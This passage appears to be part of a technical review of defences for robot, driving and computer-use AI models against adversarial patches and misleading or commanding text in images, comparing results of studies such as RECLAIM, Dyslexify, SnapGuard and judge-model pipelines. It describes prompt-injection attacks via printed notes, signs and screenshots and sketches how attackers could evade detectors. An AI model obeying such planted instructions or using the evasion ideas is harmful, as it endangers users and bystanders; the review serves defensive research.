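All the patches were in the background, away from the objects. The patch in *One Patch, Many Policies* lies under the object that the robot has to handle, and greying out that area might hide the object too.

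### Damping a feature inside the model

Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *Detect and Suppress*, change the vectors inside the model rather than the image. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks these vectors down into features, only a few of which are active at a time. They switched a patch on and off during a task and found a feature whose strength rose and fell with the patch. When a linear classifier detects signs of the patch, the software subtracts 20% to 30% of that feature from the vectors.

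The team tested UADA patches that appeared for ten frames at a time, either three or ten times per run. With ten appearances, the defence raised π0.5's success rate on long tasks from 26.0% to 32.4%. The other three gains, one for π0.5 and two for the smaller model SmolVLA, were between 1.0 and 2.4 points, which is within chance variation for 500 runs. Without an attack, the defence made no difference to π0.5's success rate but lowered SmolVLA's from 41.4% to 36.6%.

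The defence didn't help when the patch stayed in view, as a printed patch normally does. π0.5 completed 12.4% of tasks without the defence and 9.0% with it.

The defence did much better against a plain picture of a gripper. Ten appearances of this picture cut π0.5's success rate to 4.4%, a larger drop than the optimised patch caused. The defence raised the rate to 33.6%, but the team had trained a separate classifier on that picture. The gripper classifier recognised only 16% to 23% of frames with white, black or random-noise patches, so it might miss a new kind of attack. The UADA classifier flagged every frame with random noise, which is much less harmful than an optimised patch.

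### Retraining the vision encoder

Xu and colleagues published a defence alongside their EDPA attack. They retrain OpenVLA's vision encoder while repeatedly generating new patches against it:

$$\min_{E}\ \ \alpha\,\lVert E(v)-E_0(v)\rVert^2+(1-\alpha)\,\lVert E(v\oplus\delta)-E_0(v)\rVert^2$$

*E* is the new encoder, *E*₀ the original, *v* a normal image and *v* ⊕ δ the same image with a patch. The first term keeps the vectors for normal images as they were, so the rest of the model needs no retraining. The second pulls the vectors for a patched image towards those for the same image without the patch. The weight α was 0.5.

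With the new encoder, OpenVLA's success rate under EDPA rose from zero to 34.2%. It also rose from 2.6% to 21.7% under UADA and from 2.6% to 38.6% under UPA, although the training didn't use patches from those attacks. Without a patch, success fell only from 74.7% to 73.3%. With a random-noise patch, it rose from 53.3% to 72.9%, so a harmless patch has almost no effect when the new encoder is used. OpenVLA still completed only 8.8% of long tasks under EDPA.

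The retrained encoder is the same size as the old one, so it should cause no extra delay. It isn't clear whether Xu and colleagues optimised new patches against the retrained encoder. If they reused patches made for the old one, the improvement could be much smaller against an attacker who has the retrained encoder.

### Patch detectors for driving models

*NutVLM* (Peng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) first classifies each image as clean, patched or altered throughout. Its detector reconstructs the image in blocks and measures where the reconstruction fails. Large errors in one connected area suggest a patch, which the software covers in grey. Errors spread across the picture suggest that the whole image was altered, and the software treats these images differently.

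In the main patch test, the driving model Dolphins had to identify traffic signs in videos altered by an earlier attack called CADA. GPT-4o-mini graded its written answers, which no vehicle acted on. Without an attack, Dolphins scored 55.6 out of 100. The strongest version of the attack lowered the score to 50.9, so the patches did little damage even without the defence. With the defence, the score rose to 53.6.

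Kazoom, Lapid and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Lag, RAG*, ask a vision-language model whether an image contains a patch. Their software divides the image into a grid, uses CLIP vectors to find the most similar known patches in a database, and shows these examples to the model along with the image. Asking without examples gave the right answer 58% of the time, while the best version, with Gemini 2.0, reached 98%.

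The 98% comes from 400 general photos, half of them with patches, not from driving scenes. Checking each image took 2.25 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 31 metres. If 2% of normal images caused a false alarm, a car that checked an image every 2.25 seconds would get about 32 false alarms an hour. To detect a patch, the method also needs similar ones in its database, and it sometimes failed when a patch blended into a noisy background.

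### Changes spread over the whole image

Patch certificates don't cover the faint changes that *ADVEDM* and similar attacks spread across a picture. In the six-pixel example, an attacker who slightly alters all six pixels still affects the image under every mask and every pair of masks. Only a mask that hid the entire picture would remove the attack, so the first step of the proof fails. A certificate does cover a concept-level change that fits within the size limit, such as a small sticker that makes a model report a stop sign.

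RECLAIM has the same limitation because it searches for suspicious areas, and the retrieval method probably does too. A classifier like the one in *Detect and Suppress* might learn to recognise changes to the whole image, but Horiba and colleagues trained that one on patches.

NutVLM is the only defence here with measured results on such changes. When it detects one, it uses CLIP to search for a few words to add to the user's question, to try to direct the model back to the real scene. Under the strongest CADA attack, Dolphins' average score rose from 40.9 to 41.7. It rose more without an attack, from 45.0 to 46.8, so the improvement may have little to do with resisting attacks. Covering suspicious areas in grey worked almost as well as adding words, with average scores of 44.8 and 45.0.

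Retraining the encoder is a more direct approach, because these attacks move the image's vectors and the training is meant to keep them in place. Xu and colleagues trained only on patches, but the same formula would work with changes to the whole image. Peng and colleagues object that TeCoA and FARE, which also use adversarial training to make such models more robust, take a lot of computation to train. They didn't include either in their comparison.

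### How the defences compare

The table shows success rates before and after each defence, except for NutVLM, where the figures are scores out of 100. A dash means the figure is not in the main results.

| Defence and system | Mechanism | Attack | Without attack | Under attack | Added delay | Adaptive attack tried? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser, image classifier | Tests answers under pairs of masks | Any square patch covering 2% of the image | – → 83.9% | – → at least 62.1% | Up to *n*² predictions for *n* masks | Covered by the proof |
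| CertVLA, π0.5 on a physical arm | Tests movements under pairs of masks | Printed patch | 90% → – | 40% → 60% (30% certified) | – | Covered by the proof in certified runs |
| RECLAIM, OpenVLA | Edits areas that attract unexplained attention | Four patch attacks | 68.8% → 67.5% | 0–8.8% → 38.3–54.6% | 0.28 s per step on average | No |
| Detect and Suppress, π0.5 | Damps one internal feature | UADA, ten appearances | 54.4% → 54.6% | 26.0% → 32.4% | – | No |
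| Detect and Suppress, π0.5 | Damps one internal feature | UADA, always visible | 54.4% → 54.6% | 12.4% → 9.0% | – | No |
| Retrained encoder, OpenVLA | Trains on patched images | EDPA | 74.7% → 73.3% | 0% → 34.2% | None expected | Unclear |
| NutVLM, Dolphins | Covers patches in grey | CADA patches, strongest level | 55.6 → 56.1 | 50.9 → 53.6 | – | No |
| NutVLM, Dolphins | Adds words to the question | CADA on the whole image, strongest level | 45.0 → 46.8 | 40.9 → 41.7 | About 0.1 s | No |
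| Retrieval, Gemini 2.0 | Compares the image with known patches | Patches on general photos | – | 98% of clean and patched images identified correctly | 2.25 s | No |

RECLAIM and the retrained encoder were tested against three of the same attacks on the same robot model. RECLAIM did better against EDPA and UADA, and the two were about equal against UPA. The comparison is rough because the patch positions differed between the studies.

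The lack of adaptive attacks matters more than differences of a few points. Peng and colleagues call CADA adaptive, but it was designed to attack driving models, not to get past NutVLM. An attacker who knew about *Detect and Suppress* could optimise a patch both to disrupt the arm and to keep the classifier's score low. Against RECLAIM, the attacker could aim for a patch that disrupts movement without holding attention in one place. Tramèr and colleagues broke even defences that had been tested with adaptive attacks, so the uncertified results here are best read as upper limits on how well the defences work.

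### Checks over time and by other sensors

RECLAIM's results give some evidence that a defence should be consistent over time. In one test, Zhu and colleagues removed RECLAIM's memory, so that it chose a new edit at every step. Success under UADA fell from 52.9% to 4.2%, even though RECLAIM queried the model more than four times as often. This shows the value of keeping a good edit in place, but it doesn't show that comparing frames can expose a patch.

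Patches also do more harm the longer they are in view. Without the defence in *Detect and Suppress*, π0.5 completed 54.4% of tasks with no patch, 46.8% with three short appearances, 26.0% with ten and 12.4% with the patch always in view. A defence that removes a patch from only some frames could therefore still help. Acting only when several frames give the same result is less promising, since the Clemson patches misled models for seconds at a time, and a car that stores detected signs can also retain a false one.

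RECLAIM uses joint angles as a second sensor, comparing the camera image with the arm's known position. Without this check, the edits covered an average of 69% of the patch instead of 79%. Overall success fell only from 52.9% to 50.4%, which could be chance. None of these studies adds lidar, radar or a depth camera to a defence.

The evidence on whether a second camera helps is mixed. Xu and colleagues note that the two-camera models OpenVLA-OFT and π0 resisted EDPA better than OpenVLA, but caution that the models differ in other ways. In *Detect and Suppress*, SmolVLA with two cameras fell from 41.4% to 6.2% with ten appearances of the patch, a larger drop than that of π0.5 with one camera. Both studies put a patch in every camera's view. A second camera might help more if only one camera had the patch in view, but neither study tested this.

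## Defences against misleading text

A defence can try to remove an adversarial patch because the patch contains no information the robot needs. Removing all text, however, would also remove information these systems need. A car has to follow a road worker's temporary sign, and a computer-use agent has to read a web page to book a hotel.

The masking proofs for patches show the difficulty. A certificate for a picture of an empty road guarantees that nothing below a certain size, including a genuine stop sign, can change the model's answer, wherever it is placed in view.

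### Switching off the parts of CLIP that read

False labels, such as the word "cup" on a sticker, are the easier problem, because a robot that only needs to recognise objects may not have to read. *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to make CLIP ignore most text without retraining it.

Each attention layer in CLIP's image encoder has several heads, which separately gather information from the tiles and add it to the class token, the summary of the whole image. To find where the encoder reads text, the team trained simple classifiers to predict either the object or an added word from the class token after each layer. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the word was scarce in the early layers and rose sharply in the second half. By the last layer, the classifiers identified the word more than 99% of the time.

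The team then looked for the heads responsible. They added text along the bottom of 10,000 photos, so they knew which tiles contained it, and gave each head a score:

$$T=\sum_{x}\frac{\sum_{t\in\text{text}}A_t(x)}{\sum_{t}A_t(x)}$$

*Aₜ(x)* is that head's attention from the class token to tile *t* of photo *x*, so the fraction is the share of attention that falls on text. If the text fills two of 14 rows of tiles, a head that spreads its attention evenly has a share of 14%. A few heads, all in the second half of the model, scored far above the rest.

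The software switches off heads in order of their scores, setting each head's contribution to the class token to zero but leaving the tile vectors unchanged. A head stays off if this improves accuracy on photos with misleading words. The process ends when accuracy on ordinary photos has fallen by one percentage point, or when ten heads in a row bring no improvement. The software left off 8 of 144 heads in the smallest model and 29 of 288 in the next size up, ViT-L.

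Hufe and colleagues compared the result with Defense-Prefix, which Azuma and Matsui had proposed in the same paper as their RegionCLIP test. Defense-Prefix leaves the image encoder unchanged and adds one learned token before the class name in each caption. Training adjusts this token so that the caption for the real object scores highest even when the photo contains another word. The table shows the accuracy of ViT-L:

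| Test | No defence | Defense-Prefix | Dyslexify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 photos with misleading notes (RTA-100) | 54.4% | 62.2% | 71.0% |
| 180 photos with misleading notes (Disentangling) | 50.6% | 82.8% | 60.6% |
| 110 photos with misleading notes (PAINT) | 61.8% | 71.8% | 76.4% |
| Ordinary photos, 100 categories | 79.8% | 81.7% | 79.5% |
| Ordinary photos of food | 90.5% | 89.8% | 89.3% |
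| Ordinary photos of aircraft | 36.4% | 32.9% | 34.6% |

Neither method is clearly better. Dyslexify did better on the largest set of attacks, but Defense-Prefix scored 22 points higher on another. Defense-Prefix's gain on ordinary photos in 100 categories probably comes from being trained on those same categories.

Dyslexify's main drawback is that it makes models worse at reading. On a word-recognition test, it lowered ViT-L's accuracy from about 66% to 36%. Hufe and colleagues therefore recommend the altered models only where the risk from misleading text outweighs the value of reading it, and give skin-cancer detection as an example. Adding words to one set of images cut a specialised model's accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and Dyslexify restored it to 81.4%.

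Using text-detection software to find and blur words is much simpler than Dyslexify and worked better on photos with typed words. It raised ViT-L's accuracy from 51.9% to 75.1%, compared with 72.2% for Dyslexify. Blurring was more accurate at all five model sizes and hardly affected accuracy on ordinary images. However, it has to process every image, while Dyslexify adds no delay once the heads are disabled.

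The household robot that picked up stickers could use either of the CLIP defences, since it compares CLIP's summary of each object with a caption. Iranmanesh and Liu write that both reduce such errors without eliminating them. Repeating their 59 episodes with an altered CLIP would show how many wrong grasps the alteration prevents.

Hufe and colleagues did not test adaptive attacks, arguing that this isn't feasible because an attacker can't use gradients to optimise written words. But CHAI's designers found effective wording and colours by trial and error, using only a model's answers. A similar search might find text that still misleads the model through its remaining attention heads.

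### Why these methods don't stop commands

Dyslexify protects only the class token from misleading text. Models such as LLaVA also receive the tile vectors, which still contain the text, and Hufe and colleagues acknowledge that this may limit the benefit. Defense-Prefix changes the captions that CLIP compares with an image, but a vision-language model that answers in sentences doesn't make that comparison.

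Even a version that worked on the tile vectors would solve the wrong problem. A model that obeys a stranger's sign has usually read it correctly. In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, the model's explanation mentioned the note in 99.9% of successful attacks on robot-arm planners. The attack success rate is therefore roughly the product of two rates:

$$\text{ASR}\approx P(\text{mentions the note})\times P(\text{obeys}\mid\text{mentions the note})$$

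GPT-4o mentioned the note in 35.1% of trials and followed it in 76.7% of those, so it both mentioned and followed the note in 27% of all trials. Qwen3-VL mentioned the note less often, in 24.2% of trials, but the larger difference was that it followed the note in only 20.7% of those. A defence can lower the first rate by hiding the text, or the second by making the model less likely to follow it.

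### Covering the text or warning the model

The same study tested both approaches, along with a second check of the plan:

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Warning to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Second check of the plan | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Covering all detected text | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

For the second check, the same model received the image, the user's command and the proposed plan in a new conversation, and corrected the plan if it didn't follow the command. The image still contained the note, so the note could mislead the model again. On Gemini, most of the remaining failures came from notes written to look like safety or calibration notices. Even with the warning, GPT-4o obeyed two of the 20 notes every time when the user's command included sorting rules.

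None of the defences reduced the share of correct plans when the note was harmless. But the task, sorting fruit and vegetables into coloured baskets, required no reading, so it couldn't show the main drawback of covering text. The researchers warn that these defences could interfere with jobs such as reading medicine labels or finding a warehouse shelf.

The zeros for covering text are also less conclusive than they look. Each comes from 1,800 trials, but these covered only 180 combinations of note, table layout and command, each repeated ten times. All the notes were printed on paper and lay in the same place in the photos. An attacker who knew about the defence would look for lettering that the main model can read but the text detector misses. The researchers did not test notes designed to get past the defences and leave this to future work.

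### Detecting instructions in screenshots

A computer-use agent can't cover all the text on its screen, so a defence has to pick out the malicious parts. *SnapGuard* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents software that checks each screenshot before the agent acts on it. The software doesn't need a large model, and it looks for two kinds of evidence.

One is unusual smoothness. The software measures how sharply the brightness changes at each pixel, ‖∇x‖, and calculates how much this varies across the image:

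$$\phi(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\nabla x\rVert^2\big]-\big(\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla x\rVert\big)^2$$

Ordinary web pages mix photos, text and blank areas, so they tend to score high. Two ordinary examples scored about 17,000, while two malicious ones scored 457 and 2,672. The software flags scores below 4,450 as suspicious.

The software also looks for text meant to prompt an action. An attacker may write in pale letters on a white background, so the software inverts the colours of nearly white areas and runs text recognition on both the original and the altered screenshot. It then searches for four types of phrase: prompts to click something, requests for passwords, invitations to follow links, and attempts to override the user's instructions.

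In a test on 2,185 malicious and 948 ordinary images, SnapGuard detected an average of 66% of attacks and raised false alarms on 9% of the ordinary images. GPT-4o, when prompted to look for attacks, detected 55% and raised no false alarms. SnapGuard took 1.8 seconds per image, and GPT-4o took 14.5 seconds.

SnapGuard's average is higher than GPT-4o's only because it detected more of the attacks that altered images. For the five attack types that rely mainly on written instructions, GPT-4o detected 80% to 93% of attacks and SnapGuard detected 70% to 82%. In the three tests where attacks changed a page's pixels or product photos, GPT-4o missed almost all of them. SnapGuard detected 53% to 75% in two of these tests but only 13% in the third, which used full screenshots of shopping sites with altered photos. It also flagged 14% of ordinary screenshots, so in the third test it was no more likely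 to flag an attack than a normal page.

The false alarms would be a problem for an agent that takes many screenshots per task. If each ordinary screenshot had an independent 14% chance of triggering an alarm, a task with ten screenshots would have a 78% chance of at least one false alarm. But successive screenshots are often similar, so the alarms would probably cluster in certain tasks.

Du and colleagues tested stored images without running an agent, so SnapGuard's effect on task completion is unknown. They also didn't test an attacker who knows how SnapGuard works. Such an attacker could add texture to a smooth pop-up and avoid the types of phrase it looks for.

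### Limiting what text can authorise

Detection will miss some attacks, so other designs limit what an agent can do after reading a malicious instruction. The strictest design separates the user's instructions from everything the agent observes.

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy the cheapest pair of glasses in an online shop. One model receives only this request and writes the plan, which is to list the prices, choose the lowest and put that item in the basket. A second model reads the pages but can return only product names and prices. If a product page contains an instruction to send the seller a private file, the second model cannot pass it on as a command. This design does not protect against false information, so a false price could still make the agent buy the wrong glasses.

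The design is hard to apply when an agent can't plan ahead. An agent that works from screenshots often has to see a page before it can decide where to click. A screenshot also doesn't record who wrote each part of it, so the user's notes and a stranger's message arrive as pixels in the same image. In their survey of robot security, Liu and colleagues recommend that each piece of information carry a record of its source, its age and what it is allowed to influence. Software could attach such a record to an email, but not easily to one shown in a screenshot.

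Fixed permissions are a simpler defence. A shopping agent doesn't need to open a terminal or read the user's private files, so the operating system can block both actions regardless of what the model outputs. Fixed permissions are much less effective when the attack uses an ability that the task requires. An agent that answers emails must be able to send them, and all the user tasks in *AgentHijack* required a terminal. The permissions would then have to specify which recipients or commands are allowed.

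The agent can ask for the user's approval before taking actions that are sometimes legitimate but hard to undo. Ordinary software should generate the request and show the exact recipient, amount or command, because a misled model might describe the action inaccurately. Frequent requests would make the agent much less useful, and users may start to approve them without reading.

*VPI-Bench* didn't test these limits, so it is hard to say how many tasks they would stop agents from completing. Liu and colleagues argue that any test of a defence should report how often normal tasks still succeed, how often the system stops unnecessarily and how much delay the defence adds. A test that measured only security would give a perfect score to an agent that refused every task.

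### When a robot can't wait for permission

A computer can usually wait while its user reads a confirmation request. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 70 metres in five seconds, and stopping in a traffic lane to wait could cause a crash. A drone making an emergency landing may not have enough power to hover while it waits. Confirmation is more practical for a household robot that is about to pick up a knife, if the robot can hold still safely.

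Attackers can also exploit a robot's caution. Liu and colleagues describe an attack in which false safety messages make a robot controlled by a language model stop repeatedly. If a robot had to pause whenever it saw suspicious text, anyone could disable it with a printed sign.

SnapGuard wouldn't transfer easily to a vehicle. It looks for phrases typical of web attacks, and it might flag a clear sky or a plain wall as suspiciously smooth. At 1.8 seconds per image, it would also be slow for a moving car.

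Fixed permissions carry over better because software can enforce them without interpreting a sign. It can limit a robot arm's speed, or prevent a drone from landing until a distance sensor detects a flat surface. A system called Safety Chip translates safety rules from ordinary language into formal logic and removes from a robot's plan any actions that break them. Such rules can't cover every situation, and they fail if the robot's information about its surroundings is wrong. They also wouldn't stop an attack that leads to a permitted action, such as turning into the wrong street.

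To deal with the delay, the survey suggests two levels of checking. Fast geometric rules would check every movement, while a large model would review the plan less often and whenever something unusual happened.

Separating instructions from observations suits a robot arm in a factory, where a note on the table should never change the job, but a car on a public road has to obey some of the text it sees. Of the 61 defence studies that Liu and colleagues counted, 46 protect the step where a model's output becomes an action, and only five deal with misleading text and other meaningful content in the physical scene.

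### Judging whether an instruction fits the situation

Burbano and colleagues argue that authentication, which means accepting instructions only from verified sources, would fail as a defence against CHAI's signs on an open street. It can work in a home, where a device needs to recognise only a few people. In a street or disaster zone, nobody can list in advance everyone who may have a good reason to direct a vehicle. A city could give its road crews signs with a digital signature, but a passer-by warning drivers about a collapsed bridge wouldn't have one.

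The other defence is to filter out text or stop the model from reading it. Burbano and colleagues object that this removes the ability that makes these models useful in unexpected situations. They point out that autonomous cars already have trouble understanding road workers who direct traffic with signs.

Burbano and colleagues suggest an alternative in which the system judges whether an instruction is appropriate, given its physical state, its surroundings and its mission. A sign that tells a car to proceed while people are crossing would fail this test whoever put it up. They didn't build or test such a defence.

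The closest published test appears to be the one by Chang and colleagues, who divide the job among three models. An observer extracts any instructions from the image, a judge decides whether to follow the user or the text in the scene, and a planner acts on that decision. The table shows how often each system followed misleading and helpful text, before and after the team added the observer and judge:

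| Model | Misleading text followed | Helpful text followed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% → 0.7% | 65.0% → 99.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.0% → 0.0% | 3.7% → 97.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.5% → 0.7% | 45.3% → 100.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.5% → 3.3% | 9.3% → 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.5% → 0.7% | 2.0% → 90.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 3.0% → 2.3% | 5.0% → 91.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 0.0% → 0.0% | 3.0% → 38.0% |

Almost all of the improvement is in following helpful text. The misleading text rarely worked even without the defence, so the results don't show whether the judge could resist signs as effective as CHAI's.

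The judge was essential for Gemini and Claude. With only the observer added, Gemini followed misleading text 36.0% of the time and Claude 29.1%, far more than with no defence. Extracting the text seems to have increased its influence on these models. In *Repeat-After-Me*, extracting the text helped, but the software also marked it as untrusted. That label may explain the difference, although the two studies used different models and tasks.

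The table also provides little evidence about driving. Chang and colleagues tested an image-editing agent on 250 cases and a simulated household agent on 100. The judge's reported success rates, such as 99.2% and 88.8%, are possible with 250 cases but not with 100, so the table almost certainly covers image editing. In those cases, the helpful text was a copyright notice or a request not to change the picture, and the misleading text asked for a different edit or task. Telling these apart is much easier than deciding whether a detour sign is genuine. Chang and colleagues also report that the defence worked on a physical system.

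A judge can reject an instruction that conflicts with the robot's camera images, such as the claim in CHAI that a debris-covered roof is safe. It has much less evidence against a plausible lie. A false road-closure notice can have the same wording as a real one, and the road behind it may look normal either way. The judge would then need other evidence, such as a recent map, reports from other cars or a call to a human operator.

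A system could require more evidence before following riskier instructions. A car might accept a stranger's sign to slow down or take a detour, but require strong confirmation before following one that directs it past a barrier.
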